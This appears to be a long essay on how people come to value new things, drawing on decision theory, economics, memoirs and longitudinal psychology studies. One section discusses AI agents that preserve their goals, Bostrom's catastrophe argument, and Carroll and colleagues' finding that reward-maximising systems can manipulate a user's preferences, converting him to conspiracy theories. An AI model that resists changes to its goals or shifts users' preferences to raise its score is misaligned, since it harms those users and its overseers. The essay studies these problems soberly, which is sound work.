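| Pettigrew's weighted sum | The probability of each future set of values, every self's utilities on one scale, and a weight for each self | Other people's experience helps with the probabilities. The scale depends on comparisons that only people who have changed can make. She has to set the weights herself. |
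| Bykvist's prudence | How much she would like each life while leading it, on one scale | Roughly, from people like her who lead those lives |
| Briggs's actual preferences | The preferences she would actually have at each time if she took each option, on one scale | Roughly, from the same people |
| Awareness growth | A probability and a utility for outcomes she cannot describe | Only by analogy with how often, and how much, similar people were surprised |

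Nobody could give exact values for all of these, but a decision may not require them. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri gives police work a utility of 3 now and 10 once she is an officer, and conservation work 5 throughout. She should join the police if the weight on her present self is below 5/7, so she only needs to know that she cares about both selves about equally. In the example of the child, a woman who gives her two selves equal weight should stay childless unless the parent's utility is above 15. She need not decide whether it is 11 or 12, only whether it could plausibly be above 15.

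Sometimes she will not be able to say even this. If she thinks the parent's utility could be anything from 0 to 50, childlessness is certain to rank higher only when the weight on her present self is above about 0.87, which means judging almost entirely by her current values.

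## Whether a model with fixed final goals can represent new ends

Pettigrew, Bykvist and Briggs let a person's utilities change and ask which of them should count. Some economists would say that this gives up on fixed goals too early. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". When behaviour changes, an economist who takes this view looks for a change in how much money, time or effort things take. Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove this thesis directly, and wanted economists to judge it by how much it helped them explain.

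### Fixed tastes and growing skill

Music looks like a counterexample. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that people who hear good music tend to want more of it, and he treated this as a change in the people. Stigler and Becker explain it without any such change. In their model, people do not get utility from concerts directly. They get it from *music appreciation*, which they produce out of time and skill, much as a cook produces a meal out of ingredients and know-how:

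appreciation = f(time spent on music, skill at listening)

Spending more time on music produces more appreciation, and a more skilled listener gets more appreciation from each hour. Her skill, which Stigler and Becker call *consumption capital*, grows with education and past appreciation. As it grows, the same amount of appreciation takes her less time, so she chooses more of it, although she wants it no more than before.

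Suppose a woman has six free evenings. Music gives her 1 unit of utility on the first evening and more each time as her skill grows, while any other activity always gives her 3.

| Evening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 21 |
| Anything else | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

She should spend all six evenings on music. The first two give her a total of 3 less than she could have had, and the last three give her 6 more. A single unchanging utility function explains everything she did, though an observer who saw her yawn through the first concert and hurry to the sixth would probably conclude that she had come to love music. It would also explain much of what Callard's student Jane does. On this account, Jane sits through symphonies that bore her in order to build skill, and she would feel cheated by an A without the lessons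 because she would miss out on that skill.

The woman may doubt that she can learn. Perhaps music will pay her 1 forever. The second evening would reveal this, since it would pay 2 if she were learning. She could then quit and spend four evenings on other things, for a total of 1 + 1 + 4 × 3 = 14. If *p* is the probability that she can learn, trying is worth:

21*p* + 14(1 − *p*) = 14 + 7*p*

This is more than 18 when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If she needed a third evening to be sure, quitting would leave her with 12, and *p* would have to be above two thirds. A fixed-goal model can therefore represent someone who works at something without knowing whether she will ever like it, and who gives up for a good reason.

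The model also has testable implications. If the woman had only four evenings left, music would yield 10 and anything else 12, so she should not start. Stigler and Becker similarly infer that people have less incentive to invest in music as they grow old, and that education makes people listen to more of it. They apply the same reasoning to heroin, except that each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so a user may take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

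### What the listener wanted all along

Music appreciation is in the woman's utility function from the start. Before she has willingly heard a symphony, she already wants appreciation as much as a lifelong concert-goer does, and lacks only the skill to produce it. A modeller could likewise give the gardener a lifelong taste for garden appreciation, or for bell appreciation if she had taken up bell-ringing. Any new end can be redescribed as one the person always had but used to be bad at satisfying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the functions by which households turn goods into satisfactions are very difficult to determine, so evidence will seldom rule out such a redescription.

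The model also does not easily explain why Jane bribes herself with chocolate. Stigler and Becker say in a note that consistently assuming stable preferences rules out giving the future less weight. Someone who gave the sixth evening as much weight as the first would see that 21 is more than 18, and would go to the concert without needing a bribe.

Skill also doesn't account for everything that a music lover cares about. Suppose that the woman goes deaf after the sixth evening. She can no longer get anything from music, so in the model she has a reason to regret her deafness but none to care whether the local orchestra survives. Many music lovers would care, and would donate money. A modeller could add the orchestra's survival to her utility function, but because her final goals are fixed, it would have to be there before the first concert too, when she would have donated nothing. Her growing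 skill at listening cannot explain the difference, because donating doesn't require that skill.

### Uncertainty about one's own goal

The modeller could leave out skill and suppose that the woman has always liked music to a certain degree but hasn't known how much. She then learns something about herself from each concert. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines such a model, in which people's fundamental desires stay the same and their preferences change only because their information does. This model suits the gardener who had always loved slow, quiet work.

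This repair assumes that how much the woman liked music was already settled, and that listening revealed it without changing it. An aspirant may have no such settled liking to discover. Suppose someone would rank gardening above bell-ringing after ten years of gardening, but the reverse after ten years of bell-ringing. Either way, she would say she had found out what she really wanted. But the two rankings contradict each other, so the two experiences could not both have revealed the same fixed ranking.

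The modeller might reply that the woman has always ranked skilled gardening above unskilled bell-ringing, and skilled bell-ringing above unskilled gardening. This is consistent, but it attributes the change to skill instead of self-discovery. Or the modeller might say that one of the two experiences would have misled her. That is possible, but she could not tell which, because she would feel equally sure in either case.

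### A standing wish for pleasure or discovery

Perhaps the woman has always wanted something more general, such as pleasure, and music supplies it. Almost everyone wants pleasure, so the modeller doesn't have to invent a hidden taste for music. But a general goal gives her a reason to give up music for anything that serves that goal better. If a pill would give her 7 units of pleasure in an evening and her sixth concert would give her 6, she should take the pill and sell her ticket. Someone who has come to love music for its own sake might well refuse.

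The modeller can answer that the learner wants a particular pleasure, that of hearing music well. This explains the refusal, but a beginner does not yet have that goal. She has a general wish for pleasure, which does not single out music. Katsafanas would point to her curiosity and her admiration for people who love music. These may be enough for her to start, but neither is the love of music that she has at the end, and a fixed-goal model must include that love among the goals she began with.

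A wish for discovery has a different problem, because novelty wears off. Suppose discovering what music is like were worth 6 on the first evening, then 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the evenings after. A person who wanted only that discovery would lose interest around the fourth evening, just when music starts to be worth more to a learner than the alternative. Music may contain deeper things to discover, but only a listener whose skill had grown would find them.

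### A standing wish for ends

A more ingenious repair would make the permanent goal a maieutic end, one that a person achieves by acquiring other ends. For Kate, the surgeon in Schmidtz's example, that goal could be having things to live for. In the simplest version of his theory, Schmidtz takes this goal as given and uses it to justify the choice of everything else. Such a model gives Kate a reason to take up surgery without reducing surgery to a means.

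The repair assumes that the person lacks things to live for. Callard's Bill does not obviously lack them, since he already has projects of his own. Sailing or politics would also satisfy a wish for something to live for, so that wish does not explain why he chose music.

The fixed-goal model faces a harder problem after Kate has changed. Suppose a hypnotist offers to replace her love of surgery with a love of sailing that would give her slightly more to live for. Her permanent goal gives her a reason to accept, but if she cares about surgery for its own sake, she also has a reason to refuse. If the permanent goal always outweighs that reason, surgery was only ever a replaceable means to it. If it sometimes doesn't, Kate has a final goal she did not have as a teenager, and the model no longer has fixed final goals. The modeller could reply that people have more to live for if they are the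 sort who would refuse such offers. This is plausible, and it explains why the teenager would want to become that sort of person, but it does not make the permanent goal Kate's motive when she refuses.

Schmidtz quotes Harry Frankfurt's argument that people can ask what their final ends should be only if they already care about something. Schmidtz accepts this but adds, as Frankfurt does, that what they care about at the start need not be permanent. People outgrow childhood even though it is the foundation of adulthood. Every choice requires some goals that are fixed when the person makes it, but they need not be the same goals for every choice.

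### A utility function over whole histories

A modeller who assigns utilities to whole histories needs none of these repairs. A history is a complete record of what happens and what the person does. If the modeller gives the gardener's actual history a utility of 1 and every other history 0, then the gardener has maximised one unchanging utility function all her life.

The same method works for anyone, including a woman who gardens only on dates that are prime numbers and one who loved gardening until a blow to the head made her love bells instead. Because it fits every possible sequence of actions, we learn nothing about the gardener from the fact that it fits hers. It cannot predict whether she will weed the roses tomorrow or burn her tools, because the modeller can wait and give the 1 to whichever history occurs. It also treats a change that took ten years of effort the same way as one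 caused by a pill. Stigler and Becker's model is more informative because they restrict it beforehand. It requires that skill be acquired somehow, and it implies that a person with too few evenings left should not start.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make a related point about formal models of people whose preferences change. A function that depends on the whole history can trivially represent any view of how to weigh a person's earlier and later preferences, but someone has to supply the view. They also consider including the person's state of mind in the description of the world, so that one function covers all her changes. The modeller must still decide whether to score an evening of music by her tastes that evening, her earlier tastes or her later ones.

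### Describing, explaining and guiding

A model can describe what a person did, explain why she did it, or guide her while she is deciding. A model with fixed final goals can always describe what she did, because some utility function over histories fits any behavior.

To explain a change, the modeller has to state the goal before seeing how the person behaves, and identify something that produced the change. Growing skill explains well why someone who can hear more in a quartet each year comes to enjoy quartets more. It explains less well why someone begins to care what happens to a thing, as the deaf woman cares about the orchestra. Stigler and Becker acknowledged the limits of their approach, calling their hypothesis trivial in one sense because it merely tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. They also said they would welcome an explanation of why some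 people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. That question is close to the one about new ends, and an economist who assumes that everyone has the same tastes cannot answer it by saying that one person liked Mozart more.

Models that allow desires to change do not necessarily explain more than models that keep them fixed. The most general of the three models Bradley compares lets a person's fundamental desires change along with her information and prior beliefs. But Grüne-Yanoff argues in *Preference change and conservatism* that Bradley's approach works out how people revise their preferences to stay consistent once some of them have changed. It could explain why a new music lover wants to move closer to the concert hall, but not why she came to love music. Grüne-Yanoff also objects that the approach neglects an important mechanism of preference change.

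The fixed-goal model is a more useful guide than its critics might expect. A woman who is thinking of taking a music class can apply the 4/7 rule without knowing what it is like to love music. She should find out how many people like her come to enjoy music, and decide in advance when to review her progress. But the rule compares the beginner's 1 with the experienced listener's 6, which is straightforward only if her tastes stay the same. That assumption excludes the conflict between Ullmann-Margalit's Old Person and New Person.

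The assumption that tastes are fixed has strange consequences. If Paul's vampires have human tastes and have merely become better at satisfying them, their enthusiasm is an excellent reason to join them. Stigler and Becker call an addiction beneficial if past consumption adds to the skill that makes later consumption more productive, so a religious cult whose rituals became more rewarding every month would qualify. This may not matter to an economist who only wants to predict attendance, but it should matter to a recruit deciding whether to join, because the model counts his later satisfaction in full however the cult produced it.

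If the woman's tastes will change, she needs the common scale and the weights that Pettigrew's model requires, and she may be unable to tell beforehand which kind of change she will undergo. The 4/7 rule is safest when, by her current standards, she would be glad to enjoy music as much as experienced listeners do.

### Artificial agents that keep or change their goals

AI researchers have asked why an agent with final goals would ever let them change. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that it usually would not, because an agent that keeps its goals is more likely to achieve them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow lists "desire preservation" alongside self-preservation and acquiring resources as means that supposedly serve a wide range of ends. Bostrom used this idea in 2014 to argue that superintelligent machines would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

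Suppose, in the music example, that lessons would change an agent's utilities but not its skill. By its present utilities, an evening of music is always worth 1, so six evenings of music are worth 6, while six of anything else are worth 18. The agent should therefore refuse the lessons, however much it would love music afterwards. If it instead scored each evening by the utilities it would have that evening, the music would be worth 21 and it should accept. The first method makes aspiration look like a mistake, while the second implies that the agent should adopt whatever goals are easiest to satisfy.

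Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that abandoning a goal is instrumentally irrational. A LessWrong forum discussion of the paper includes the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but does not press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she never neglects a goal while she has it. A critic replies that she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and is giving up something necessary for it.

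The critic is right if, on the first day, Marian wants the wall to end up blue even if her desires later change. But people do not want everything in this way. Schmidtz observes that if Ulysses expected the Sirens to destroy his desire for broccoli, he would just plan to eat something else. He ties himself to the mast because he wants to survive no matter how he feels about it later. Someone who takes up music usually keeps the ends she would protect against a change in her desires. This explains why she can accept a new end without betraying the old ones, but not why she would work for it.

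This is a practical problem for developers because an AI system can change the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues represent those preferences as reward functions, which score the system's actions, and let those actions change the reward functions. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new ones. A system that maximizes the total score, judging each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will convert him if it has three or more steps. A system that serves only his initial preferences will not convert him, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either encouraged undesirable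 influence or was too cautious to be practical.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. If we replace the conspiracy theories with symphonies, the system that converts Bob looks more like a good teacher. The numbers don't determine which changes of value are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's work on this problem. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues trace the difficulty to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that expected utility theory does not explain how. They recommend that an AI assistant follow the standards of a good assistant instead of maximising the satisfaction of its user's preferences.

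Much of the field still uses the simpler picture. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences in their place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that personalised assistants still aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer, without allowing for changes in the user or in society.

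Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the model by Carroll and colleagues. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and assume that every interaction with an AI system can change them. They restrict how the system may influence a person. For example, it must not create too much conflict between the layers or leave the person with too much regret about the whole process. A thorough enough change would satisfy the limit on regret, as becoming a vampire does, so Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation. Within these limits, the system tries to increase the person's true well-being over the whole period, though they concede that nobody can observe it directly. Their model thus allows all of a person's preferences to change but gives the machine a fixed final goal.

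## Case histories of people who came to value something new

Philosophers invented Jane and Kate and decided what their motives were. Memoirs, letters and other records describe real people, whose motives nobody could decide in this way, and sometimes include awkward details that an invented example would leave out. But most of the writers already knew the outcome, and each had a reason for telling the story.

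### Mill and Wordsworth

John Stuart Mill grew up wanting to reform the world. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once. He recalls in his *Autobiography* that the answer was no, and that he fell into a depression. He remained convinced that caring about the good of humanity was one of the surest sources of happiness, but knowing this "did not give me the feeling". He still had the belief involved in valuing the good of humanity, but he lacked the emotions that valuing also involves.

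In the worst months of his depression, John Stuart Mill read all of Byron to find out whether poetry could rouse any feeling in him. It made him worse, because Byron seemed as weary of pleasure as he was. His recovery began by accident, when he cried over a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth's shorter poems out of curiosity, expecting no relief, and found that they were exactly what he needed.

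Older motives explain part of this. Mill had loved mountains since an early trip to the Pyrenees, and Wordsworth wrote about mountains, so on a fixed-goal model the poems could count as a new way to enjoy scenery. Mill thought his love of scenery was only the foundation. He says that Walter Scott described scenery better, and that a second-rate landscape does it better than any poet. The feeling that Wordsworth expressed in response to scenery was what affected him. Another motive explains more. After the crisis, Mill had concluded that people need to cultivate their feelings as well as their intellects, and he had become interested in anything that might help. In Callard's terms this was self-cultivation, although Mill did not expect Wordsworth to contribute to it.

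It is less clear that poetry became a final end for Mill. He admits that he long valued Wordsworth less for the poems' merits than for what they had done for him. He and his friend John Roebuck spent two evenings debating Wordsworth and Byron. Roebuck loved poetry, music and painting but denied that they helped to form anyone's character, while Mill insisted that they did. Roebuck sounds more like someone who valued the arts for their own sake. But Mill's interest outlasted his need for comfort. Robbins (1981), in *Mill's Autobiography, Literary Essays*, describes Mill's growing appreciation of drama, painting and architecture, and the literary essays he wrote in the 1830s.

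Mill drafted the *Autobiography* in 1853 and 1854, about 25 years after he read Wordsworth. He said he wrote it partly to acknowledge his intellectual and moral debts, which gave him a reason to credit Wordsworth with a recovery that, by his own account, had started earlier.

### Changes that people did not seek

According to Augustine's *Confessions*, his friend Alypius came to love gladiatorial shows, which he had detested. Alypius was studying law in Rome when some friends and fellow students dragged him to one. He told them that they could bring his body but could not make him watch, and he shut his eyes. Then a fighter fell and the crowd roared. Alypius was curious, and confident that he would despise whatever he saw, so he looked. He enjoyed the bloodshed. He went back to later shows and brought other people with him, and gave them up only much later.

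Alypius may have had an older taste that the gladiators satisfied. Augustine reports that Alypius had been obsessed with the circus games in Carthage until he took a chance remark in Augustine's class as a rebuke and stopped going. A defender of the fixed-goal model could say that Alypius had always loved spectacles and discovered in Rome that this one also satisfied him. The case is unusual because the supposed hidden taste was visible before the change. But the evidence for that taste also comes from Augustine, who put the two stories side by side. *Book Six*, part of James O'Donnell's commentary on the *Confessions*, treats them as a single story about *curiositas*, a sinful appetite for seeing things.

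Augustine describes Alypius's excitement but does not say whether Alypius thought the shows worthwhile. If he still thought them vile, he was more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict than someone who had gained a new value.

Augustine did not see any of this, because Alypius had gone to Rome before him. Augustine wrote the story roughly fifteen years later, when both men were bishops. Paulinus of Nola had asked Alypius for an account of his life, and when Alypius hesitated out of modesty, Augustine offered to write it. In the *Confessions*, Augustine uses the story to show that Alypius learned to trust God instead of himself. The story would have shown this less well if Alypius had simply acquired a taste for gladiators through repeated visits.

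The psychologist and philosopher William James collected many accounts of religious change in *The Varieties of Religious Experience*. He defines conversion as the process, "gradual or sudden", by which a divided and unhappy self becomes unified and happy through a firmer hold on religious realities. His term is broader than Ullmann-Margalit's, since a convert in James's sense need not feel compelled.

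Some of the people William James quotes in his lecture *Conversion* were not looking for religion. Alphonse Ratisbonne, a freethinking French Jew, disliked the Catholic clergy, especially his brother, who had become a priest. In Rome in 1842 he walked into a church to look around while a friend ran an errand, saw a vision of the Virgin Mary, and came out ready to give up his fortune and, if necessary, his fiancée. An Oxford graduate who drank heavily sat down one afternoon in July 1886 with a religious book that a young woman had sent him, hoping to impress her with his literary criticism. He stopped at a Bible verse he had read scores of times before, and felt that God was in the room.

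James suspects that such changes develop outside a person's awareness. Ratisbonne had been joking about Catholicism with his friend, but for days he could not get a prayer to the Virgin out of his head, and he dreamed of a black cross the night before he converted. The graduate, a clergyman's son, had felt remorse for years. James also cites the psychologist George Coe, who studied 77 people who had converted or tried to. Hallucinations on the edge of sleep, odd impulses and similar experiences were much more frequent among those whose change had been striking. This helps to explain why some people convert suddenly, but not why they come to love God rather than something else. One could suppose that they already had a hidden motive, but one could just as easily suppose that a person who comes to love music already had a hidden taste for it.

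The graduate's change seems to have lasted. He came home drunk the next day, but nearly nine years later he wrote that he had never wanted a drink since. Ratisbonne wrote his letter only a few months after his vision, too soon to know whether his new devotion would last.

### Changes that people worked for

Other converts had been trying to change. *James on Conversion* (2012) explains that James, following his student Edwin Starbuck, distinguished volitional conversions, which people consciously choose, from conversions by self-surrender. One of Starbuck's correspondents described a conversion with elements of both. After two weeks of revival services, this person decided to go to the altar or "be lost", felt a sudden bliss, and resolved to give up a "pet ambition" of wealth and social position. Old habits got in the way, so the convert worked systematically to overcome them, and reported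 that within a year "my ambitions were of a different order". Fear of damnation explains the decision to go to the altar, much as the hope of heaven explains why Pascal's gambler goes to mass, but it does not by itself explain the loss of interest in wealth, since a frightened person could renounce money and still want it.

Henry Alline had prayed, read and tried to reform himself in order to be saved, but one evening in March 1775 he concluded that none of it had brought him any closer to salvation. He stopped trying, gave himself up to God, and felt his guilt disappear. Within half an hour he also wanted to preach, and he spent the rest of his life doing so. His efforts may have prepared him for this change, but he did not experience them as a process of gradually understanding better what he was seeking.

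Callard's training as a classicist is much closer to what her theory describes. In her early twenties, she began a doctorate in classics at Berkeley. She could see something good about the life of a classicist, but thinks that if asked what she hoped to gain, she would have said something vague about "a fulfilling life". She was trying to like classics, rather than trying it out to see whether she liked it. She worked through thousands of pages of translation, composed Greek prose in the styles of Herodotus and Plato, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin.

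She began to see its value. Walking past the T-shirt stalls on Telegraph Avenue, she felt that she was carrying a whole ancient world inside her. She felt grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts, and responsible for keeping the texts available to new readers. Valuing something involves emotions and reasons like these, and she seems to have had few of them at the start. Katsafanas could still explain them as he explained his love of running, by saying that an early liking grew as she discovered more to like.

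Callard then left classics for a doctorate in philosophy. She calls her career as a classicist "brief and doomed" but gives no reason for the move. She may have lost interest in classics, or found that what she had loved in it was philosophy. She says the two subjects were close, given her specialisation, so much of what she had come to value may have survived. Either way, a person can acquire a good part of a new value and then build her life around something else. Callard published the story in 2017, as a philosopher, to illustrate the difference between aspiration and self-cultivation.

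Alcibiades is the one clear failure among these cases, and he is partly fictional. Plato wrote Alcibiades' first-person speech in the *Symposium* decades after the party where it is set, so it shows how a perceptive writer imagined such a man, not what the historical Alcibiades felt.

In the speech, Alcibiades recalls a night when he offered Socrates his body and his possessions, telling him that nothing mattered more to him than becoming the best man he could be. According to Wolfson, Callard takes the episode as evidence that Alcibiades was really trying to change. On her reading, he was pursuing philosophy and honour at the same time, and was to blame for not aspiring enough. Wolfson replies that Alcibiades describes pursuing Socrates. He expected that in return for sex, Socrates would "teach me everything he knew". Socrates turned him down and proposed that in future they consider things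 together, which was an invitation to do philosophy. Alcibiades complained that they had not had sex, and changed the subject.

Wolfson has the better reading of that night. Alcibiades was asking for something very like the A that Jane would refuse if it came without the lessons. Wolfson compares him to the person in Burnyeat's example who has only heard that skiing is enjoyable. However, Alcibiades also says that philosophy has bitten him in the soul like a snake, which suggests he had more than secondhand information. In the speech just before his, Socrates describes how love of one beautiful person can lead by stages to love of beauty itself. Being drawn to Socrates could therefore have been a first step towards philosophy, though Alcibiades did not take the next one.

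### Comparing the cases

| Person | Did they seek the value? | Do older motives explain the change? | Did it last? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | He sought to cultivate his feelings, but expected no relief from Wordsworth | Largely | Yes | Self-cultivation, with luck |
| Alypius | No, he resisted it | Perhaps, if he loved all spectacles | For a long time | None |
| Ratisbonne | No | Only if he had hidden ones | He wrote too soon to know | Converting |
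| The Oxford graduate | No | Remorse explains some of it | At least nine years, nearly | Converting |
| Starbuck's correspondent | Yes | Fear explains the decision | At least a year | Opting, then self-cultivation |
| Alline | He sought salvation, not a vocation | They explain his search | Yes | Converting |
| Callard | Yes | In part | She left the field | Aspiring |
| Alcibiades | Callard says yes, Wolfson no | He wanted honour, and he wanted Socrates | He never changed | Failed aspiring, or none |

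Alypius fits none of the categories. He did not opt or aspire, because his friends forced him to go. He did not convert in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, because he was sure that he would leave unchanged. He did not drift into enjoying the show, because he made only one decision, to open his eyes, before he began to enjoy it. He may have drifted afterwards, as he kept going back.

None of these people drifted into a new value. Drifting is probably common, but people who drift have no decisive moment to describe and may never notice that their values have changed.

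### How the new self tells the story

People are also more likely to write about changes that succeeded. James mentions that candidates for conversion at revivals are often disappointed, but few of them would have written to a psychologist about it. Coe's study was better in this respect because it included some of them, which let him compare them with people who had changed strikingly. When he tested them under hypnosis, nearly all the disappointed candidates were less passively suggestible than most of those who had changed, though his numbers were small. Similarly, nobody recorded how many reluctant students at the amphitheatre were sickened by what they saw.

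A community can also teach its members how a change is supposed to go. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, questioned 652 members of his society in London, and all of them said they had been delivered from sin in an instant. Wesley said that if even one in twenty had described a gradual change, he would have believed it, and he concluded that the change is usually instantaneous. But he had counted only members who were "exceeding clear in their experience", which may have excluded people whose change was slow and hard to date. Methodists also held that salvation required a crisis of this kind, so the members' agreement could mean either that they had all changed instantly or that they had learned to describe their lives that way.

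Even a writer outside any church may borrow the pattern of a religious conversion story. The Victorian Web points out that Mill's loss of belief, depression and recovery resemble standard Evangelical accounts of conversion, as Mill himself recognised. He says that some lines by Coleridge, which he had not read at the time, describe his state exactly. He remembers "next to nothing" about the speeches he gave that winter. He and his wife read an early part of the draft together and marked passages to change. Robbins reports that this was mostly because she thought he had told too much of the truth about his defects. The scholar Pierre Courcelle suspected that Augustine adapted the circus story about Alypius from an ancient tale in which a philosopher reforms a drunken youth, although *Book Six* is more cautious.

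The most serious difficulty is that people describe their earlier selves after they have changed. Ratisbonne later shuddered at his former "iniquities", but he had been chatting contentedly in a café before he walked into the church, and he left no account of his life from that time. Callard's evidence that she could not say what she wanted from classics is also retrospective, since she is guessing how she would have answered a question nobody asked her. Ullmann-Margalit's categories are hard to apply to such cases because they depend on what someone believed at the time, which a changed person is least able to report.

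Details that do not suit a writer's purpose deserve more trust. Mill says he picked up Wordsworth out of curiosity. He had no obvious reason to invent this, and it spoils the simpler story of a sick man who looked for a cure and found it. The Oxford graduate's report that he got drunk the day after his conversion deserves less trust, because it helps his story by making the nine sober years that followed more impressive.

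## Studies that follow people's values through life events

Psychologists can ask people what they value around the time of a new job, a move abroad or a birth, and ask them again months or years later. This means they do not have to rely on people's memories of their earlier selves, as readers of Mill and Ratisbonne do.

### How psychologists measure values

Most of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten broad values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. As Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, explain, the ten values form four families:

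- conservation: security, conformity and tradition
- openness to change: self-direction, stimulation and hedonism
- self-enhancement: achievement and power
- self-transcendence: benevolence, which concerns people close to oneself, and universalism, which extends to everyone else

One of Schwartz's questionnaires lists 57 items, such as "authority (the right to lead or command)". People rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Another describes imaginary people, such as someone who wants everyone to be treated justly, and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. Both questionnaires get closer to what people value than asking them what is valuable would. Callard, for example, might say that opera is valuable, but she would hardly call it a guiding principle in her life. Still, the questionnaires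 record only what people say matters to them, not what they feel or do.

Some people give everything a high rating, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings. Suppose a woman rates all ten values 4. After having a child, she rates security 6 and everything else 4, so her average rises to 4.2. Her adjusted score for security rises from 0 to 1.8, while her other nine scores each fall by 0.2, even though she cares about those values as much as ever. Because the adjusted scores measure priorities, they cannot show that someone has come to care more about one thing without caring less about the rest.

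Actual changes in people's values tend to follow Schwartz's circle. In *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009), Anat Bardi and colleagues found that when one value becomes more important to someone, compatible values rise slightly and conflicting ones fall. Subtracting each person's average rating from their scores could produce some of the falls, but not the rises.

Following the same people over time matters because a difference found in a single survey can have several explanations. If older people care more about tradition, they may have changed as they aged, or they may have grown up in more traditional times. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year Dutch study, makes this point about generations. Similarly, if police officers value conformity, the job may have changed them, or conformists may have joined the police.

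Even measuring people before and after an event is not enough, because they might have changed without it. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years and found that conservation values became more important on average. Many people have their first child at about this age. Researchers therefore need a comparison group:

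effect of the birth = change among new parents − change among similar people who did not have a child

If conservation rose by 0.15 among the parents and by 0.10 among the others, only 0.05 would be left for the birth to explain.

### People who fit before they arrive

Psychologists call it *selection* when people choose a setting that suits the values they already have, and *socialisation* when the setting changes their values to suit it. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues looked for both in three groups in Britain.

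| Group | Comparison | Difference at the start | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 police trainees, followed for nine months | 912 people of similar age in Britain | Conformity +0.73, power +0.56, self-direction −0.21 | Conformity −0.17, power 0.00, self-direction +0.10 |
| 131 psychology students, followed for two years | 65 business students | Benevolence +0.46, universalism +0.51, power −1.19 | Benevolence −0.01, universalism −0.07, power +0.15 |
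| 151 Polish migrants, followed for eighteen months | 471 people of similar age in Poland | Conformity −0.49, power −0.73, self-direction +0.17 | Conformity +0.01, power +0.34, self-direction +0.15 |

The trainees' starting differences are in standard deviations of each person's own ratings. The trainees' later changes and all the students' figures are in points on the nine-point scale, and the migrants' figures are in points on a six-point scale. All the starting differences in the table are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce them. Of the later changes, only the migrants' increases in power and self-direction are statistically significant.

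The trainees first answered in their second week, when they had taken an oath and been fitted for uniforms but had not yet worked alongside experienced officers. They already had the values one would expect of police officers. Nine months later, after they had made arrests, their average values had hardly changed. With a sample of only 39, however, Bardi and colleagues could have missed a change smaller than about half a standard deviation.

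The students might have changed in the first weeks of term, before anyone surveyed them. Bardi and colleagues therefore also questioned 107 prospective students, 8 to 11 months before their courses began. The future psychology students already cared more about benevolence and universalism than the future business students did, and much less about power, so their courses could not have caused these differences. However, psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more. This change could have been either a cause or a result of their interest in management.

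These results are strong evidence of selection, but they do not show how the students acquired their values. Callard would expect people to fit a vocation before they enter it, because she thinks they begin learning to value it long before they decide. A fixed-goal model predicts the same fit, since it assumes people choose what serves the goals they already have. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to start following people years earlier, before they had thought about a career.

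### Values before and after migration

Migrants change their home, work, friends and language all at once, so Bardi and colleagues expected more socialisation among them. They measured how far the migrants' whole set of values differed from that of British people, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. The difference fell from 0.31 soon after the migrants arrived to 0.16 eighteen months later. Bardi and colleagues conclude that the migrants' values became more British.

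The two values that clearly changed do not fit this conclusion well. The migrants' self-direction was already close to the British average when they arrived, and then rose well above it. Their interest in power started below both the British and Polish averages, so its rise brought it closer to both. They may simply have regained an ordinary interest in status once they had settled in.

The migrants also probably did not choose Britain because they already had British values. On the same measure, Poles who had stayed in Poland differed from British people by only 0.21, less than the new arrivals did. The migrants seem to have been unusual in both countries. People who leave home may care little about power and conformity wherever they are going.

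In a 2011 study, Jan-Erik Lönnqvist, Inga Jasinskaja-Lahti and Markku Verkasalo followed Ingrian Finns, whose families had lived in Russia for generations, as they moved to Finland, and measured their values before they left. Researchers could reach these migrants before the move because many prepared for it together. *The mixed blessings of migration* (Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues, 2015), a study of well-being, surveyed 225 Ingrian Finns who were taking Finnish language courses before they migrated.

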